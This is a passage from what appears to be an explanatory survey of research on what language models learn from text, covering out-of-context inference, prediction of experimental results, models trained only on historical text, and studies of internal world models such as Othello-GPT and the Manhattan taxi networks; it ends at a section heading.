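To test this route, Abreu and colleagues divided the fictional facts into 5,000 clusters, gave each expert a different pattern of knowledge, and varied how strictly the experts kept to their own subjects. At the strictest setting, an expert's chance of writing down a fact matched their accuracy on the fact's cluster. At the loosest setting tested, an expert who knew nothing about a cluster still wrote down a fifth of the facts that came up. The model's accuracy rose as the experts became stricter. With enough experts, it came close to 100 per cent, even when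 each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts.

Language models may also learn which sources deserve more weight. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which other training text confirmed the statements of some sources and contradicted those of others. The models learned more from the reliable sources. This would help on subjects where uninformed people write as much as informed people, provided that something in the text distinguishes the two groups.

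### Combining what no one person holds

One document might give a composer's birthplace, and another might name the river that runs through that town. Someone who has read only one of them can't say which river runs through the composer's birthplace. Researchers call this a two-hop question because it takes two connected facts to answer.

Abreu and colleagues tested this ability by giving each expert a single cluster of facts, then asking a model two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, with each fact held by a different expert. They used a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Its training data contained paragraphs of single facts and, to teach it the form of the task, up to 80,000 two-hop sentences that an individual expert could have written. The model learned nearly all the single facts. It correctly answered 34 per cent of the two-hop questions that no expert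 could have answered, compared with 20 per cent for shortcuts such as naming whatever most often goes with the second half of the question.

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-hop examples, but the experts' knowledge limits how many such examples can exist. Rewording the paragraphs of single facts raised accuracy to 37 per cent, while rewording the two-hop sentences made no difference. Letting the model write out the intermediate fact before answering (chain of thought) raised it to more than 60 per cent. This gain is large, but it comes from a different, easier task, because once the model has written down the birthplace, it needs only one more fact that some expert knew.

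The model had therefore learned both facts needed for many answers but could not combine them in a single step. Abreu and colleagues attribute the partial success to a preference for simple solutions. As the number of two-hop facts grows, storing each one separately takes more capacity, while a general procedure for chaining two facts stays the same size. Their framework does not cover the discovery of a skill that none of the experts had.

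### Facts that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could infer a fact never stated in its training data by combining indirect evidence from many documents. Their safety concern was that a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training text but leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it.

In their best-known experiment, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, on a small data set of distances and directions between known cities and five places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but none of the documents in the data set stated this. They gave only facts such as its distance to Sydney, 16,900 kilometres. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model could not pick a near neighbour, and the researchers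 added random errors to the distances so that they would not match figures the model had memorised.

The fine-tuned models named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked what people eat in the unnamed place, and given foods from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, they assigned the right answer a probability of 57 per cent. Most of the inference seems to have happened during training. When the researchers put up to 200 of the training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt and did not let it write out any reasoning, it essentially failed.

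Four other tasks produced mixed results. Models that had seen only inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as "19" and "6" for dividing by three and rounding down, could often write down its definition. They struggled with more complicated functions, and they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when combining two functions. Other models saw only individual tosses of a biased coin. Those whose coin had a bias of 0.8 gave that value a higher probability than those whose coin had a bias of 0.7, although the models rarely stated the bias accurately. Telling these two coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so the models must have combined information from many documents. When the training data alternated between two functions and named neither, the models identified the pair more often than chance but still did badly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5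 on every task the researchers gave to both.

Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of that time were unlikely to make such inferences in dangerous situations, which would require much more complex reasoning. Their data also concentrated the evidence far more than ordinary text does. But pre-training offers more varied evidence, which could make the inference easier.

Models can fail at much simpler inferences. In experiments on the "reversal curse", models that had learned a new relationship from sentences like "A is B" could not recall it as "B is A". A person who learns that a town is the capital of a country can normally name the town when asked for the country's capital. Treutlein and colleagues' models, however, could sometimes work backwards from a function's output to its input, even though they had seen only the forward direction. The researchers suggest that the models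 already knew from pre-training how to invert simple functions, whereas nothing in pre-training helps with an arbitrary link between two new names.

The same kind of inference can also lead a model to false conclusions. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models and concluded that a single mechanism produces both sound generalisation and hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. The model learns to associate one fact with another whether or not the first causes the second. If several fictional people in the training data live in Paris and speak French, the model can correctly infer that another Parisian speaks French. If those people also happen to keep parrots, the same mechanism would lead the model to infer that the other Parisian keeps one too.

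A model can also infer facts about itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which models learned from examples to choose the riskier of two options and then, when asked, described themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) says that models that had learned to write insecure code could report that their code was insecure. These models may have recognised the pattern in their training data, much as GPT-3.5 recognised Paris, without any special access to themselves.

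Self-prediction experiments are a harder test, because the model has to predict what it would do in a particular situation. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of the same behaviour, so a pattern in the data cannot easily explain the advantage. The advantage appeared only on fairly simple tasks.

### Predicting the results of experiments

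A model may also be able to predict the results of an experiment from a description of its method. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested this with BrainBench. Each of its 200 main items paired an original abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version that the researchers had altered to report a different result. A model's answer was the version it predicted with the lower loss. Fifteen models averaged 81.4 per cent correct, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4 per cent, and those with the most expertise on each item averaged 66.2 per cent.

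The models might have memorised the papers or noticed clumsy editing. Luo and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing each model's loss on a passage with how well ordinary file compression shrank it. The test items showed no signs of memorisation, although the Gettysburg Address did. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated before training ended. They did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed between the two versions, so most of their advantage came from relating the result to the background and method.

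How they did so is less clear. The difficulty of items for models correlated only weakly with their difficulty for people (0.15), whereas the same items tended to be hard for different models. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also did well on BrainBench. Success therefore does not require reading as people do, which fits the view that models pick up statistical regularities among methods and findings across thousands of papers. Base models also outperformed the chat versions made from them, so post-training did not create the ability.

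Predicting a result outright is much harder than choosing between two abstracts. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) drew 405 questions in physics, chemistry and biology from studies published after March 2025. Some were multiple-choice, and others required a number or a written prediction. Fifteen models, including the since-replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14 and 26 per cent. Human experts scored about 20 per cent.

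The experts had a better sense than the models of which results they could predict. They were right about 5 per cent of the time on questions they considered hard to answer without running the experiment, and about 80 per cent of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time, however predictable they rated the question. On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more often right when they were more confident. Part of the reason may be that Luo and colleagues measured confidence as the difference between two losses, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state it. A model may give more likely outcomes a lower loss and still be bad at reporting how sure it is.

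Background information chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, but background the models wrote themselves often lowered it. The models apparently had trouble recognising which parts of their own knowledge were relevant.

Language models have had moderate success at forecasting the results of AI research. The system in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) picked the better of two research ideas in 63.6 per cent of cases when tested on unpublished projects, whose results could not have leaked. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained to make such comparisons matched or beat much larger general ones. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5 on forecasting the scores reported in newly posted papers that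 search engines had not yet indexed. Its average error was 15.0 points, compared with 25.5 for always guessing the average score. A model can therefore predict something about a result before anyone has published it, though usually much less than the experiment will show.

### Why discoveries come with mistakes

To discover anything, a model must give some probability to statements it has not read. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) worked out how much, building on a 2024 argument by Kalai and Vempala about hallucination. That argument starts with facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 200 of 1,000 documents each state a fact found in no other document, then roughly 20 per cent of further documents will contain facts that are not in the first 1,000. A model whose probabilities match reality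 must therefore give unseen statements a probability of about 20 per cent. Kalai and Vempala assumed that all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, which made nearly all new statements false.

Science is less arbitrary, because existing knowledge makes some conjectures much more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a set of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Among the candidates a model proposes, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). On average, the model makes one mistake per discovery if every candidate has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and nine if each has a 10 per cent chance. For a well-calibrated model with plenty of data, the total probability of a discovery is at most about β times the share of facts seen once. If β is 0.5 and that share is 20 per cent,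 the limit is about 10 per cent.

The researchers then trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result published after the model's training data ended. When they raised the share of facts that appeared only once, models from two families made more discoveries, and greater variety in the data did not explain the increase. The effect weakened when repeated training on the same data made the models less well calibrated. These discoveries filled gaps within a known format, which is much less than developing a new scientific theory.

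### Models that have read only old text

A historical discovery would be a good test of whether a model can go further than the people it learned from, if the model had not already read about it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to forget later knowledge does not reliably remove it, especially when that knowledge bears on a question only indirectly. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates the problem. The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of theories and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence in a new way, as Einstein's account of Lorentz's physics did. Three of the five cases came from history and two were made up. The model chose correctly 87 per cent of the time when it could see the real names, and 48 per cent, no better than chance, when the researchers disguised them.

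Several groups have therefore trained models entirely on old documents. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and a 1913 cut-off. Both groups measured their model's loss on short descriptions of historical events. Talkie's loss rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. TypewriterLM's loss also rose for events after its cut-off, while a modern Llama model's stayed fairly flat. Some of the increase may come from unfamiliar names and vocabulary, so the increase is only a rough measure of how well the past predicts the future.

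Levine and colleagues also tested whether a model trained without any text about digital computers could learn to program. They showed it several short Python functions and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved a few. In one case, it was shown a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues report that every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to an example. Models trained on the modern web did far better, but the models trained on old text improved slowly as they grew. Producing the decoder was a small achievement, but it required some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, in a programming language that did not exist when the model's training text was written.

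Keeping modern information out of historical training text is difficult. Libraries add stamps and catalogue notes, editors add introductions, and some scanned books are misdated. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google". Talkie contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and an earlier version could list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president. Modern knowledge can also enter after training on the historical text, because developers often use current models to train a chatbot. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM's training replies almost entirely from words in the historical source passages.

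Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the most demanding version of the test, asking whether a model with a 1911 cut-off could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The published attempts in physics are hard to interpret. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason about observations that 19th-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, so any success would be partly due to training other than prediction. The card for a related model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, reports that the standard GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900.

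Failure would be just as hard to interpret, because the models trained on old text are weak in general. On a test of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43 per cent and talkie 56, while a modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 77. A model that struggles with school science is unlikely to find general relativity, so its failure to do so would be little evidence of a limit on learning from text.

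Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects language models to fail the test for a deeper reason. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds rules in many observations, deduction draws consequences from premises, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein had very few observations to generalise from, and he could not have deduced his premises, because his deductions started from them. Zahavy accepts that a language model given those premises could plausibly make the deductions. But he argues that it could not have formed the premises itself, and that forming them may require a model of the physical world built from more than text.

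The historical point is persuasive, but the inference from it to what a network cannot do is less so. Models sometimes propose explanations that their data suggest but do not establish, as GPT-3.5 did with City 50337, and nobody has shown the limits of that ability. Frontier systems have also contributed to new mathematics, including the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Uzunoglu and colleagues mention, but these systems have had post-training, so they are poor evidence about prediction alone.

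*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests another test, in which researchers invent a world with hidden laws and ask a model to find a simple theory of it. Nobody could have written about those laws in advance, so the model could not have learned them from its training text. The researchers would also know that a simple theory exists, which is not certain for the open questions in physics.

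## What do models represent about the world that text describes?

Researchers have trained networks only on sequences produced by small worlds with known rules, such as a board game, a street map and a set of planetary orbits. A network that predicts these sequences well might use a world model, meaning an internal representation of how part of the world is and how it changes, or it might use a long list of surface correlations. Researchers can check for a world model because they know the true state of the small world at every step.

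### Reading activations and editing them

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can test whether the activations contain some fact, such as whether a square on a board is occupied. They record the activations in thousands of cases with known answers and train a small program, called a probe, to predict the answers from them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network. If the probe is accurate on new cases, the information is in the activations.

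Even if a probe can read a fact from a network's activations, the network may not use that fact. The activations also carry traces of the tokens the network has read, so a powerful probe might work out the answer from those tokens by itself. Or the network might compute the fact as a by-product that affects none of its predictions. To test this, experimenters change the activations until the probe gives a different answer, then let the network finish its computation. If the output changes as it would if the fact were different, the network was using the representation.

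### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) took both steps with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing a disc on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped discs. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the list of moves so far. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the network received neither the rules nor any information about which squares are adjacent.

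After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorisation could not explain this. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than linear probes did on an untrained network. The best nonlinear probe was wrong about only 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe was wrong about at least 25 per cent on an untrained network given the same moves, so the probe was not simply computing the board from the moves.

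For the edits, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's reading for that square changed. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise partly restore the original board. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the network averaged 0.06 errors against 2.59. No training game could have contained those boards, so the result is hard to explain unless the network was calculating legal moves from the represented discs.

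The linear probes had failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single set of weights for "black" can work on every turn. With the new labels, linear probes could read the board, and simple additions to the activations were enough to control the predicted moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. They recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features.

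### Chess, places and dates

The Othello experiment grew out of work on chess. In 2021 Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on chess games and found that it usually predicted legal moves, which suggested that it was tracking the pieces. They did not examine its activations, but Karvonen examined those of a chess-playing language model in 2024. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) includes Karvonen's result among several findings of internal world representations, along with others in Othello and maze-solving.

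Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024) reported that models trained on ordinary text have directions in their activations that correspond to where places are and when things happened. The representations of place names form a rough map of the world when projected onto a suitable plane.

Later work has found other shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week and a helix for calendar years, and has linked such shapes to statistics of the training text. A map might arise simply because people tend to mention neighbouring places together. Such a map would still contain geographical information, but a probe can't show whether the model uses it to answer a question about distance. In their study of a street-navigation network, Beckmann and colleagues could read latitude and longitude from its representations of intersections with an R² of 0.988, where 1 is a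 perfect fit, but noted that they had not shown the network using those coordinates.

### Tracking what is uncertain

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly, but most text leaves its reader uncertain about the situation it describes. An ideal predictor of such text assigns a probability to each possible hidden state and revises these probabilities, together called a belief state, after every token.

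Suppose a ship's log contains one word a day, "fair" or "rain". The weather is always in either a settled or an unsettled spell, but the log doesn't record which. Rain falls on 10 per cent of days in a settled spell and 70 per cent of days in an unsettled one, and each night there is a 20 per cent chance that the spell changes. A reader who considers both spells equally likely expects rain with a probability of 40 per cent. If the next word is "rain", the settled spell gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the unsettled spell gets 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the probability that the day was in an unsettled spell is 0.35/0.40, or 87.5 per cent. Allowing for a change overnight, the probability of an unsettled spell the next day is 0.875 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.2, or 72.5 per cent, which raises the probability of rain that day to 53.5 per cent.

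In general, let η(i) be the current probability of hidden state i, and let T(i, x, j) be the probability that state i produces token x and changes to state j. After the predictor sees x, the new probability of state j is

η′(j) = Σᵢ η(i) T(i, x, j) / P(x),

where P(x) is the total probability of x under the current beliefs. With two hidden states, a belief is a single number and fits on a line. With three, it is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For some simple processes, the points that an ideal predictor can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

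In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on the output of such a process, which had three hidden states and three tokens. They used linear regression to look for a plane in the space of the final layer's 64 activations where each input fell at its correct belief. The inputs formed the fractal on the plane they found. This pattern had emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression put every input at the centre of the triangle.

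The researchers used a second process to test whether the network kept more information than it needed to predict the next token. This process generates two random bits followed by a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. A predictor that doesn't know where it is in the cycle can reach 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95), but not distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). So training on the next token alone led the network to keep information that is useful only for predicting later tokens. The researchers had to combine the activations of all layers to find this information, because the final layer no longer held all of it.

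*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, builds this geometry. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) found matching geometry in two network architectures, including for processes that are naturally described using the mathematics of quantum states. Beliefs based on classical approximations of those processes fitted the activations much worse.

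An exact belief about a world with many parts would take many numbers to store. If each of five parts takes three numbers to describe, the combined state takes 3⁵ = 243, of which 242 can vary freely, while separate beliefs about the five parts have only 10 free numbers in total. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on tokens that each merged the outputs of five independent processes, and its activations came to occupy about 10 dimensions. When the processes were not fully independent, so that separate beliefs lost some accuracy, the networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later.

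All of these processes were artificial. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) moved closer to ordinary language by hiding a variable in text written by Google's small model Gemma 2. At every token, one of eight hidden settings slightly altered Gemma's activations. The settings formed a ring, and the active one changed to a neighbour about once every 20 tokens. A new transformer trained only on the resulting text represented an ideal observer's beliefs about the setting moderately well (R² = 0.49). The active setting could be identified from the transformer's representations 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer who knew the process fully. The transformer had also learned the ring. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders of the eight settings, the true one fitted its representations best. A network trained on text in which the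 setting jumped at random showed no such pattern.

Evidence from large models trained on real text is weaker. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that base models represent their estimates of a distribution's properties, such as its mean and spread, on curved surfaces in their activations, but only in numerical settings. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for groups of features that might together represent a mixture of hidden states. In five of 13 candidate groups, the mixture predicted the next token better than any single feature did, which was not true of any of the three randomly assembled groups. One of the five, which seems to track grammatical person, also scored highest when Levinson edited the activations, but its score (0.42) was close to that of a random group (0.36). Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

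### Good routes and an incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues argue that predicting legal moves is too easy a test. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

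Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence gave a taxi's start and destination, followed by the compass direction of every move. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths, and some from random routes. All of them almost always predicted legal turns. Given new pairs of start and destination, the network trained on shortest routes produced the shortest possible route 97 per cent of the time.

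The researchers then checked whether each network treated two routes to the same place alike. Two taxis at the same intersection with the same destination can take exactly the same routes from there, however they arrived. A network with a perfect map would score 1 on this test. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. A map reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A reconstruction from correct routes with the same rate of random errors looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors alone did not explain the distortions.

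The difference showed when the researchers forced the networks to take detours. When they replaced 1 per cent of moves with the legal move the network ranked lowest, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 66 per cent. Replacing 10 per cent of moves cut it to 6 per cent. The random-walk network still produced valid routes about half the time when 75 per cent of its moves were replaced. The same pattern appeared in Othello, where Li and colleagues' network trained on random games played almost perfectly despite detours, while their network trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert games and shortest routes rarely include unusual situations, just as Pomerleau's driver rarely left the middle of the road.

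Two years later, Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk network's activations and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections from the activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy, and for 89 per cent of the moves they tested, they could also identify the next intersection. To check that the network used the map, they changed its represented position to a different intersection near the destination. The network then chose the right move from the new position in 93 per cent of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and inserting random intersections worked in only 8 per cent of cases. A separate representation encoded the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

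The failures arose because the network stopped representing the taxi's position reliably. Its representations of thousands of intersections overlap in a small part of the activations. Training rides started about nine moves from their destination, but test rides were typically 32 moves long or more. Late in a ride that was still far from its destination, the signal for the taxi's true position weakened, and the signal for another intersection could become stronger. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the score for treating equivalent routes alike rose from 0.52 to 0.69. That score had been misleading, because the activations correctly placed both taxis at the same intersection in all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including the 94 that failed the test.

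In the two networks trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections by the same standard, although both networks had a working compass. The 2024 conclusion that the networks' maps were incoherent therefore seems right for those two but wrong for the random-walk network, even though all three almost always made legal turns.

### Accurate orbits without gravity

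In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also explains falling objects and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network could learn Newton's law from orbits (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999.

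The researchers then trained the network further on a small number of examples to output the gravitational force on each planet. If it already represented masses and distances as Newton's law uses them, a few examples should have been enough, but the forces it predicted were inaccurate. It still didn't learn the law when given more examples from 10,000 solar systems. A program that searches for formulas to fit data found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of the network's outputs. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

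This result shows that a network can predict accurately without learning a general law. But the training task did little to favor learning one. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on each other, so every orbit around the sun was an ellipse, and the network could predict the planets' positions by continuing the ellipse.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two random words. The trained network had only partly recovered the order of the intervals. Liu and colleagues instead gave small transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that errors would not build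 up. When a network could see 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could see only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

The equation of motion explains why. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

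2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network given only two positions has to calculate the acceleration, which in this simulation is the force per unit of mass. A network given a longer record can fit the ellipse instead, and the networks with longer records predicted more accurately. Training favored whichever description predicted best from the available information, which was not always the one a physicist would call deeper. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so they did not show that the networks used either description.

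### Collections of local rules

Another objection concerns how a network works out the state of its world, even if it does represent that state. Vafa and colleagues' orbit paper cites two analyses from 2024, one of Othello-GPT and one of a model doing arithmetic, which found "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model. In Othello-GPT, many independent rules each seemed to handle a small part of the board. For example, one rule might flip the disc between two particular squares when a player had just moved on one and already had a disc on the other. The evidence could not rule out a single general procedure working alongside these rules.

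A network can use local rules and still represent the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches the network for individual rules, but also describes a two-step process in which the network updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. Since a transformer cannot replay a long game move by move in one pass, it may be sensible to calculate the board by applying many small rules in parallel. However, such a set of rules can have gaps where training examples were rare. Li and colleagues' success with unreachable boards does not rule out these gaps, because they put the altered board directly into the activations. This tested how the network gets from a board to its legal moves, but not how it gets from a list of moves to a board.

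Vafa and colleagues found a related shortcut. When they trained an Othello network further to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. On new tasks, networks also tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same moves. The networks seem to have learned only as much about the board as predicting the next move requires.

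The taxi network, however, had both this kind of grouping and a detailed map. Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns had similar representations. During training, the network first grouped intersections by their legal turns and only later developed distinct representations for intersections within a group. The grouping remained useful because confusing two intersections with the same exits doesn't cause an illegal turn.

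### What "has a world model" can mean

Definitions of "world model" do little to settle these disputes. According to *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning researchers often use the term narrowly, for a learned function that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and an action. Othello-GPT would not qualify, because it was trained without rewards. Zhu counts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions, which would include almost every network described here. It is more informative to ask which specific claim a test supports and how that test can go wrong.

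| Claim about the network | Test | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Its activations contain the state of the world | A probe, compared with a probe on an untrained network | It can fail if the experimenter looks for the wrong variables, such as black and white discs |
| It uses that state to predict | Edit the state and check the output | It doesn't show how the network calculates the state |
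| It represents how states connect | Read off or edit the state, apply an action and check the next state | A network can have the right connections and still lose its place |
| It copes with unusual situations | Detours, and different routes to the same state | Failure doesn't show which part of the process broke down |
| It has learned the law behind the data | Train it briefly on a new task that needs the law | The original task may never have required the law |

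The random-walk taxi network passes the first three tests but only partly passes the fourth. The orbit network of 2025 predicts almost perfectly but fails the last test. People who ask whether either network "has a world model" without saying which claim they mean can end up arguing about different claims. Beckmann and colleagues suggest studying "world modeling" instead, as a set of abilities that can develop separately.

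Most of the evidence comes from games, maps and simulations, because these tests are easiest to run where researchers can write down the true state. A large language model learns from text about millions of subjects, with plentiful and varied evidence on some and very little on others. The taxi and Othello results suggest that the quality of its representations will vary in the same way, so representing one subject well is weak evidence that the model represents another well.

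## How does a model represent a situation described in words?

A few ordinary sentences can describe a situation that nobody has ever been in, whereas an Othello board has a fixed set of squares and Manhattan has a fixed set of intersections. This is possible because language is systematic. People who understand "the dog is under the table" and "the judge is in the lift" also understand "the judge is under the table". Using only words that readers already know, a writer can describe a new room and the people in it, each with a mistaken idea of what the room contains.

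The number of possible descriptions grows quickly as details are combined. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) built test stories from templates in which two characters each fill a different container with something different. They had 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents to choose from, so a single template allows 103 × 102 × 21 × 20 × 23 × 22 stories, or about 2.2 billion. No model could have read more than a tiny fraction of them. To predict them all well, a model has to learn what each part of a description contributes. It can then work out from the description alone what is in the room, what might happen to those things and what each person would expect.

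This involves more than cloning a set of authors. None of those authors wrote about the new room, so the model has to use what it learned from the training text about how situations develop, such as what people do when they can't find something, or what happens to an ice cube on a radiator. Each new sentence changes the situation, so the model has to apply this knowledge again. It must also infer who is writing, since a thriller and a police report continue differently.

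A good predictor would need that, but a real network might use a simpler method, for example favouring the last place mentioned.

### The missing scissors

In a short invented story, Nadia leaves a pair of scissors in a drawer, and Emil moves them while she is out of the room. To predict how the story continues, a model has to keep track of where the scissors, Nadia and Emil are, which events each person witnessed, where each believes the scissors are, and what Nadia wants. Each sentence changes only some of these facts.

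| New sentence | What changes | Effect on likely continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia puts the scissors in the desk drawer and goes out to the garden. | The scissors are in the drawer, and Nadia knows it. | "The scissors are in the" leads to "drawer". |
| While she is outside, Emil moves them to the toolbox in the hall. | The scissors are in the toolbox. Emil knows this, but Nadia's belief stays as it was. | "The scissors are in the" now leads to "toolbox". "Nadia thinks the scissors are in the" still leads to "drawer". |
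| Nadia comes back in to cut some string. | Nadia has a reason to look for the scissors. | "She opens the" leads to "drawer", although the scissors are elsewhere. |
| The drawer is empty. | Nadia learns that she was wrong, but not where the scissors went. | She may call out to Emil or search the desk. She is still unlikely to go straight to the toolbox. |

A small change in wording can alter these expectations. If the story included Nadia watching Emil through the window, the scissors would be in the same place, but "drawer" would be a poor prediction in the third row.

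Actions are also evidence of what characters know. Suppose the story leaves a 10 per cent chance that Nadia saw Emil move the scissors, and the next sentence has her walk straight to the toolbox. She would do that 90 per cent of the time if she had seen him and 5 per cent of the time if she hadn't. The chance that she saw him rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or about 67 per cent. The calculation is the same as for the ship's log, with Nadia's knowledge in place of the weather.

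### Base models and mistaken characters

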